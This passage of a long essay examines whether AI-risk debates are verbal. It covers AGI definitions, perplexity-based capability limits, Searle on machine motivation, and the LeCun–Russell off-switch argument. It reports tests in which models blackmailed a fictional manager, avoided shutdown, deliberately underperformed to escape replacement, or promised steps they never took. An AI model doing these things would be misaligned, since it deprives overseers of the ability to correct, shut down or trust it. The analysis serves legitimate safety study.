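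On the podcast, LeCun also called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", and said that neural networks trained on tokens, the small pieces into which language models cut text, would never get there. That same month Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. This disagreement remains under the ban, because it can be restated as whether, by the end of 2028, a system made mostly by scaling up today's language models will be able to do most of what an office worker does. But it fails Chalmers's last check, because settling it would not help settle whether people are "general". LeCun and DeepMind were therefore having two separate arguments, one about vocabulary and one about what language models will be able to do.

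Language models have improved greatly since then. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, reports that one of OpenAI's models has begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. LeCun could answer that he had already named calculus as something computers mastered decades ago, and that the hard part is what any cat can do. A fairer test of his forecast might be the one Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

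### The danger without the word

The advocates' argument doesn't depend on the word "general" either. It depends only on the claim that companies may build machines that beat people at research, hacking, persuasion, planning and running factories before anyone can make them reliable. Someone who accepts LeCun's calculation can still believe this.

His view of human limits may even make the claim more plausible. LeCun and three co-authors develop the podcast argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, and that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. If people are also good at persuasion or computer security only by human standards, machines have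 a lot of room to surpass them.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to beat broad ones, because a system that spreads finite energy over endless tasks has almost none left for each. If they are right, skill at hacking, persuasion and long-range planning might end up in separate machines, none able to do much harm unless somebody connected them. That would be a real reason to worry less about a single rogue system. But the evidence so far points the other way. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that as language models got better at predicting text, they also advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. LeCun himself relies on a different reassurance, that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Whether he is right does not depend on whether any intelligence is "general".

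### Chollet and Yudkowsky, 2017

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, who was then at Google, had made a longer case against general intelligence eight years earlier. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argued against the prediction that a machine good at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same, until people were far behind. Yudkowsky published a reply within two weeks.

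Much of the essay is about how much any mind depends on its surroundings. Chollet wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably do badly, and that children who grow up without human company never become capable adults. He thought that most of what lets people solve problems is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

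Yudkowsky replied that the average includes countless worlds of pure noise, while the actual world has a lot of order that a better brain can exploit. The same reply works against LeCun's calculation, because nearly all the rules it covers are random lists of yes and no answers that nobody would want to learn.

Restated without the word "intelligence", Chollet's claim in this part of his essay is that what a mind can achieve depends on its body, tools and teachers. Yudkowsky can accept this, since AI companies already give their models the internet, a library and millions of users to practise on. The two still disagree about how much more a better brain could do *in the same surroundings*. Chollet thought it could do not much more, and pointed out that most people with exceptional minds lead ordinary lives. Yudkowsky thought it could do far more, because the gap between any two people is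 tiny compared with the gap between people and chimps.

Chollet's other argument does not depend on the claim that minds are shaped by their surroundings. He treated science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help with the next discoveries. The resources that go into science have grown exponentially, but he judged that progress has been roughly linear, because each discovery is harder than the last and larger fields are harder to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that scientists could not improve their own brains during that time, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the mind that does the research.

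Diminishing returns alone don't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Suppose an AI does research at a speed proportional to its ability and takes a year to double that ability. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that each further doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before. Because the AI now works twice as fast, it finishes the next doubling in nine months and the one after that in under seven. Mathematically, it would complete infinitely many doublings within four years, though physical limits would stop it first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the next one takes eighteen months, the one after that takes twenty-seven, and there is no explosion.

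So Chollet and Yudkowsky could both accept that improvements get harder to find and still disagree about whether the difficulty grows faster than the ability to find them. This factual question has nothing to do with whether intelligence is general. Davidson thought it could go either way after METR's results from Anthropic.

### What would count as AGI?

People who forecast AGI still have to say what they are forecasting. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the existing definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

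The definition with the widest scope comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). They score a system π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the system can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Legg and Hutter therefore give nearly all the weight to environments with simple laws, whereas LeCun's calculation makes people look incapable because it weights every rule equally. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every environment. That objection seems hasty, since the weights shrink so fast that a system could fail in almost all environments and still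 score well. A more serious drawback is that nobody can calculate K in general. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI, so it can't be used to decide whether any current system qualifies.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead (Morris et al., 2023). It rates a system's performance separately from its breadth, so a chess program can be superhuman and narrow. A "Competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of mostly mental tasks, an "Expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The researchers rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging", the lowest level for general systems, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. METR's results suggest that models have improved a lot at software tasks in the three years since, but to move up a level, a system must perform at that level across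 most of the range of tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human cognition and weight them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Equal weights make the total hard to interpret. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90%, yet it would be unable to remember the next day what a colleague had told it.

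In a 2019 paper, Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, arguing that a developer with enough data can get a high score on any known task. His ARC puzzles are meant to test this efficiency. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Checking whether a system meets that definition requires figures on how much paid work AI could take over.

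Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against all of these approaches except Legg and Hutter's. The claim held under a definition based purely on performance, but failed under DeepMind's ladder, Hendrycks's test and Chollet's. He found too little evidence to judge it under OpenAI's definition. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so some of these verdicts may have changed. But they came from the same evidence about the same systems, and in his view the definitions measure different quantities. He gives the example of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as AGI, so by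 the method of elimination the dispute was verbal.

Aguilera Briones also thinks that better AI can't be relied on to end such arguments, because the definitions reflect different values. This may be too pessimistic. If one system got full marks on Hendrycks's measure, reached DeepMind's "Expert" level and did most paid work, nearly everyone would call it AGI, whichever definition they used, though LeCun would still object to the word "general".

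### Who gains from a vague word?

Goldfeder and colleagues blame terminology for much of the disagreement among people who expect a near-utopia, people who regard AI as a normal technology, and "doomers". They say the vagueness of "AGI" has made the debate more polarized than it needs to be. They propose a new term, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans can do and can also do things humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

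They certainly show that people use "AGI" in many senses, but not that these differences divide the camps. We can check by putting the new term into the old argument: companies may build SAI, and nobody yet knows how to make SAI reliably do what its makers intend. An advocate could accept this version without changing the rest of the argument, and a skeptic would object to it for the same reasons as before. The definition of SAI also includes the word "important", and people will disagree about which tasks are important.

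The paper anticipates the complaint that the dispute is "merely one of semantics" and replies that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. This is a fairly open metalinguistic negotiation. The paper adds that its proposed goal points towards self-supervised learning and world models, methods LeCun has promoted for years.

Aguilera Briones wants people to record connections like this one, though it doesn't make SAI a bad definition. He argues that whoever defines AGI determines when somebody can announce its arrival, and that the announcement can move share prices, trigger regulation and redirect public money. Without an agreed rule, each party can promote the threshold that suits it. He proposes that governments ask who wrote any given definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. He also says that an author with a stake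 in a definition isn't necessarily wrong.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a definition under which OpenAI could declare AGI only after generating $100 billion in profits. The date mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such an arrangement may reward a company for delaying the announcement or for being vague about what its models can do. Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, argued that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. All of these parties could have agreed on what GPT-4 could do and still disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

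Interests can't be the whole explanation, since academics with no such contract have disagreed for decades about how to define intelligence. Aguilera Briones says that contracts and laws that mention AGI can't work until somebody defines it, but that research on how AI systems behave and the risks they pose can go ahead without the label.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that would depend on a number instead of a label. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity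 as the measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness something that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast amount of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. At each point in a text it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69.

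According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options for each token, and the newer model's to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI takes these measurements on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so this "IQ" measures only how well a model predicts that code.

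It is also hard to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed nearly all of the progress between those two models.

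That progress came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his post, gives these figures, with Anthropic's index of overall capability in the last column:

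| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is 12 points behind it. Kaplan also objected that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. He expected a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

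Kaplan and Pachocki agree about what perplexity measures. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a problem and proposed basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". They disagree about how much a limit should rely on perplexity, which depends partly on a forecast of how companies would respond once the limit applied to them. LeCun's forecast also matters, because if predicting tokens can never lead to machines that rival people, a limit on how well they predict tokens would restrict the wrong capability.

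Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit even though they think existing models might become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They also worry that companies could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. An auditor would spot that trick. It would be harder to judge a company that switched from training its models to predict the next token to training them to predict several at once, because the change might be a way round the limit or just a better method. Somebody would have to decide, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would check or where the first limit should be.

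## Must a machine be conscious, or want anything, to be dangerous?

LeCun's other reassurance was that a machine can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. The philosopher John Searle went further and argued that a computer can't want anything. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might destroy them while pursuing some other goal. Searle replied that computers aren't conscious, so they have no beliefs, desires or motives, and nobody needs to fear their malice.

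Both reassurances rely on words that can describe either a feeling or just a pattern of behaviour. A thirsty man wants water, and people also say that a thermostat "wants" to keep the room at 20 degrees.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

The review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in The New York Review of Books and builds on Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. His answers may be perfect, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle also distinguishes simulating a thing from duplicating it. An artificial heart pumps blood, but a computer model of a heart does not. Searle thinks today's computers only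 simulate thought, though he allows that somebody may one day build a machine that duplicates a brain, including its consciousness.

His argument against Bostrom goes roughly like this:

1. A computer running a program is not conscious, however well it behaves.
2. Only a conscious being has real motivation.
3. So a superintelligent computer would have no real motivation.
4. A machine would need motivation to set out on its own to destroy people.
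5. So no superintelligent computer will set out on its own to destroy people.

The word "motivation" changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. In the second and third steps it has to mean felt desire, since that is what Searle thinks requires consciousness. In the fourth it only has to mean whatever makes a system choose actions that lead to one outcome rather than another, because that is enough for a machine to do the damage. Using Chalmers's subscripts, we can call these motivation₁ and motivation₂. If every step is about motivation₁, the fourth is doubtful, because Searle hasn't shown that only felt desires can lead a machine to kill people. If every step is about motivation₂, the second is false, since a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate and Searle is sure it feels nothing.

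Searle anticipated part of this objection. He granted that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess. But he wrote that if we fear a *maliciously* motivated machine, the malice has to be real, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He is right about malice, but Bostrom hadn't predicted any. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Bostrom's description of his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Bostrom added in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his book's concerns.

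Other advocates gave similar replies. Hibbard (2014) wrote in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger is in what a machine does, and pointed out that Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without supposing that they had minds. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) quotes an earlier paper in which Chalmers avoided the issue by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its software efficiently did something nobody had intended.

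Searle could still say that a machine will kill people only if a person programs it to. He wrote that it is easy to imagine somebody doing that. Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, answers with the example of a chess program. Its makers give it the aim of winning, and it tunes itself by playing a huge number of games against itself. It may end up moving both rooks to the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. Häggström is happy to call this a "z-desire" (z for zombie) and to agree that the program feels nothing, but it still moves the rooks. He sees no reason why a far more capable machine couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way.

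Stated without the words "motivation", "want" and "desire", Searle's claim is that no feeling accompanies anything a computer does, and Bostrom's is that a computer could choose a series of actions that kills everybody. Both claims could be true. Searle and Bostrom may really disagree about whether a computer can be conscious, and Chalmers would count that as a bedrock dispute, but settling it wouldn't show whether a computer is dangerous.

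Searle would have a better argument if planning as well as a person required consciousness, because then a computer that could never be conscious could never plan well enough to be a threat. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule out such a requirement. But Searle cannot make this argument, because according to Häggström he has admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, whether or not the copy would be conscious.

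If Searle's first two premises are right, machines will not resent serving people, so films in which they rebel out of wounded pride get the psychology wrong. A machine that kills somebody isn't to blame, although the people who built it may be. Switching one off does it no harm, whereas if it were conscious, people would have to take its well-being into account. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine adds that if people rewrite a computer's instructions to keep themselves in charge, it will have "no objection to it". That is true if an objection has to be felt, but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and LeCun argued in 2019 about whether a machine might still act to stop the rewriting.

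### The robot that fetches coffee

The argument began when LeCun posted "Don't fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the Facebook comments that followed.

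Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a model that specifies the situations a machine can be in, what it can do in each, and the probability and reward of each result. A robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If delivering the coffee is worth one point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. The plan with the highest expected score therefore includes pressing the button, even if the chance of being switched off is only one in a million. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

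The others changed the problem in different ways, and with a few more invented numbers we can see what each change does.

| What the robot does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 |
| Disables the person | 1 |
| Disables the person, with a 5% chance that others retaliate and stop it | 0.95 |
| Disables the person, after its makers add a 10-point penalty for doing so | −9 |
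| Locks the door so that nobody can reach the switch, with the same penalty in place | 1 |

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back (the third row). Russell answered that this is a different problem from the one he had set. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anybody. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

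The fourth row shows LeCun's main reply. He wrote that the dangerous behaviours are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that leaving those terms out would be like building a car without brakes. He is right about this robot, since any penalty above 0.01 points would be enough. In the last row, the penalty doesn't cover doors, which is the kind of gap that worried Russell's side. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

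LeCun had other defences too. The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Its makers would include a way to add new terms to the objective whenever it did something unexpected. Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and a virus far less intelligent than a person can still kill one. If all else failed, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. (He made much the same claim about specialization in his later argument against general intelligence.)

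Adding terms to the objective later is the most important of these options, and also the one that Russell's argument most directly undermines. If people change a coffee robot's objective to fetching tea, it will fetch less coffee. A robot that scores its plans only by how much coffee they produce would therefore rate preventing the change above allowing it, for the same reason that it disables the person.

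### What LeCun and Russell disagreed about

Russell had earlier told a journalist that it is "simply and mathematically false" that machines would have no self-preservation instinct. LeCun had said they would have none unless somebody built one in. LeCun meant a hardwired drive like hunger, which evolution gave animals, while Russell meant that staying switched on helps with nearly any task.

This part of the dispute between LeCun and Russell was verbal. Without the words "instinct", "drive", "want" and "goal", LeCun's claim is that nobody has to reward a machine for staying on or for controlling others. Russell's is that a machine that picks actions only by how well they complete a task will pick ones that keep it on whenever that helps complete the task. Neither denied the other's claim. LeCun wrote that he understood the argument perfectly well, and his point about the robot after the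 coffee has arrived assumes that the robot had a reason to protect itself before then.

LeCun added that subgoals of this kind influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do, and cited orangutans, which don't live in groups and don't try to dominate each other. His claim about subgoals is factual, but orangutans are weak evidence about machines that people train to finish tasks. In Russell's problem, the number of points at stake alone determines how strongly the subgoal influences behaviour.

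Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

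This is a forecast about how companies will build and correct AI systems, and it doesn't use the word "want." LeCun expected early mistakes followed by repairs, as happened with jetliners that lost wings. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the harm. Russell thought this proved *his* point, because the company had given a bad objective to a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, worried that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. He also suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not. If so, they also disagreed about values, namely how much risk is acceptable.

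TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that confusion "hangs thick in the air" because nobody noticed that they should have been debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best plan for a machine, or that training produces such behaviour. The complaint seems fair. Russell showed that one simple objective leads to a bad plan, and LeCun replied that other objectives don't, but neither said how likely developers are to end up with either kind.

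### What brakes might cost

Researchers have since tried to design some of the safeguards that LeCun thought would be simple. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses when it would be a good idea to give a machine the primary goal of being turned off.

Russell proposes making the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 95% chance that carrying on gains one point and a 5% chance that it will scald a child, which loses ten. If it disables its off switch, its expected score is 0.95 minus 0.5, or 0.45 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the person uses it only when the child is in danger, its expected score is 0.95. So an uncertain robot has a reason to let people stop it. Thorstad (2026), a skeptic, makes a related point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. When someone asks a machine to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would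 be bad, and a machine that cares at all about what people want should respond to it. He compares it to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The argument works only if the machine cares somewhat about what people want, and the advocates doubt that developers can count on this.

Thorstad also describes a method that trains agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one. In one small game, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. The specially trained agent chooses the short game and the long game equally often, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand coins. It won't resist being shut down, but it is also worse at its job. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax, and thinks people should find out how bad the shutdown problem is before they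 accept it. If safety measures make AI much less useful, LeCun's comparison with brakes is weaker and Mallah's worry about companies selling unsafe AI becomes more serious.

### Testing language models

LeCun also wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had a design for one, people debating the risk were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies now let language models send emails, edit files and run programs, so researchers can watch what the models do when a shutdown would prevent them from finishing a task.

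In the best-known test, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional company emails showing that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), several models attempted blackmail in setups that gave them no other way to achieve their assigned goal. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

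Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such cases in real use, but it described the behaviour in strong terms. It wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" (passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on AI "scheming" for this kind of language. They compare the field to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and read too many human traits into their animals. They ask for better theory and more rigorous experiments. Their criticism goes beyond vocabulary, because an anecdote about a model's behaviour is weak evidence however it is worded.

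Palisade Research ran a second well-known test. In the version Thorstad summarizes, thirteen models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told to put shutdown above any other instruction.

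Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
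| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The team concluded that the model was trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions. The model's written reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One researcher compared the setup to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game.

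A commenter replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this. In the commenter's view, the model avoided shutdown because shutdown got in the way of its task, and it stopped doing so only because it gives even more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown for the sake of a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency. They agreed about what the model had done. Several replies later, the researcher said his crux was whether people can control an AI's goals in each session. He thinks the worst outcomes become fairly easy to avoid if people can type in a rule that overrides everything else and the AI obeys it. The commenter expected such rules to fail as companies train models on longer tasks. LeCun and Russell had a similar disagreement, but about adding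 terms to an objective rather than giving instructions.

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He disputes that they will resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The Palisade test put nobody in danger and was a single study of a single task. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models it tested. But Google DeepMind did not try those instructions on Grok 4, and later research covers many more tasks.

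### Does a model protect itself or its task?

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published the broadest of these tests in November 2026. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, for a total of 6,944 runs. In each scenario, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about the agent itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks, and the report will get it deactivated. They define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They make no claim about intent, so they can count cases without settling what a model "wants".

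By this definition, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all runs, the step the person needed never happened. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and then didn't, so someone reading only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

Even a definition based on behaviour leaves room for argument. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of the cases counted towards that score, it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though they grant that deferring can be reasonable. If those runs were not counted as delay and contained nothing else objectionable, the score would fall to about 35%.

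One can ask whether a model avoids shutdown when shutdown would not hinder its task, instead of asking whether it wants to survive. Google DeepMind's test found no such avoidance, but Zhang and colleagues found some cases that seem to show it. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Agents blocked the threatened outcome in 24% of runs when it was permanent deletion and in 12% when it was a restriction.

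Other results fit the task explanation better. An agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool, agents resisted in 64% of runs, compared with 51% when it would remove the agent itself. Much of what the benchmark counts as self-preservation may therefore have little to do with agents protecting themselves. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would break rules when doing so was useful, and found that they rarely did overall. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful to the task had more effect than telling the agent that its existence was at stake, and the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

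The two explanations call for different remedies. Making the threats to agents less severe reduced the cases in which they cited their own fate, but not those in which they cited the task. Providing a more reliable fallback for the work, or giving the agent less freedom, reduced only the cases in which they cited the task. A developer who treats "self-preservation" as a single problem could easily choose the wrong remedy.

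None of this shows how a much more capable system would behave outside a test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. They warn that the rating does not estimate how likely the danger is. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever reach that standard for the most dangerous behaviours, since a realistic enough test might itself be dangerous. Thorstad's demand for evidence from situations where catastrophe is at stake may therefore be reasonable but impossible to meet.

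## Is the argument about uploading a mind an argument about words?

Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer that runs it. Searle, who denied that computers have real motives, would say that such a computer only simulates the person. Uploading has been part of the argument about AI risk for decades, partly because it would be one way to build a machine with human abilities. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the reasoning in three steps: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long (by which he meant within centuries), and if they do, there will be AI.

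Hanson went further and expected uploads to be the first machines with human-level minds, because engineers could copy a brain piece by piece without understanding how it thinks. He wrote an essay, "If Uploads Come First", in 1994 and a book about an economy of uploads, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. So far his forecast looks wrong, since language models already do many kinds of skilled work and nobody has uploaded a human brain.

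Uploading also came up as a way for people to keep up with machines. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains. He describes several methods:

- **Destructive uploading:** technicians freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation.
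- **Gradual uploading:** tiny robots each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, until none of the original neurons are left.
- **Nondestructive uploading:** a scanner records the brain in enough detail without harming it. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

When people argue about whether uploading "would work", they may mean that the copy would behave like the original, that it would be conscious, or that it would be the same person. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

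### Would the copy behave like the original?

People can discuss uploading a mind without using any disputed word. For example, they can ask whether Dave's friends could tell him from his upload by exchanging messages with both. Evidence could settle that question if anyone could build the upload.

Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does and whatever surrounding chemistry matters. Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include this adaptation, though this might take centuries. He added that the copy needn't be exact, because brains are noisy and an upload only has to stay within roughly that range of noise.

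The philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci is much less confident in *Mind uploading* (2014), his reply to Chalmers in the same book. John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes him as saying that neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, and that nobody knows whether silicon neurons could function as well. Pigliucci calls this "an exclusively empirical question". Danaher agrees that it is a serious obstacle, because engineers would have to leave something out to avoid just building another biological brain, and what they left out might be the part that mattered.

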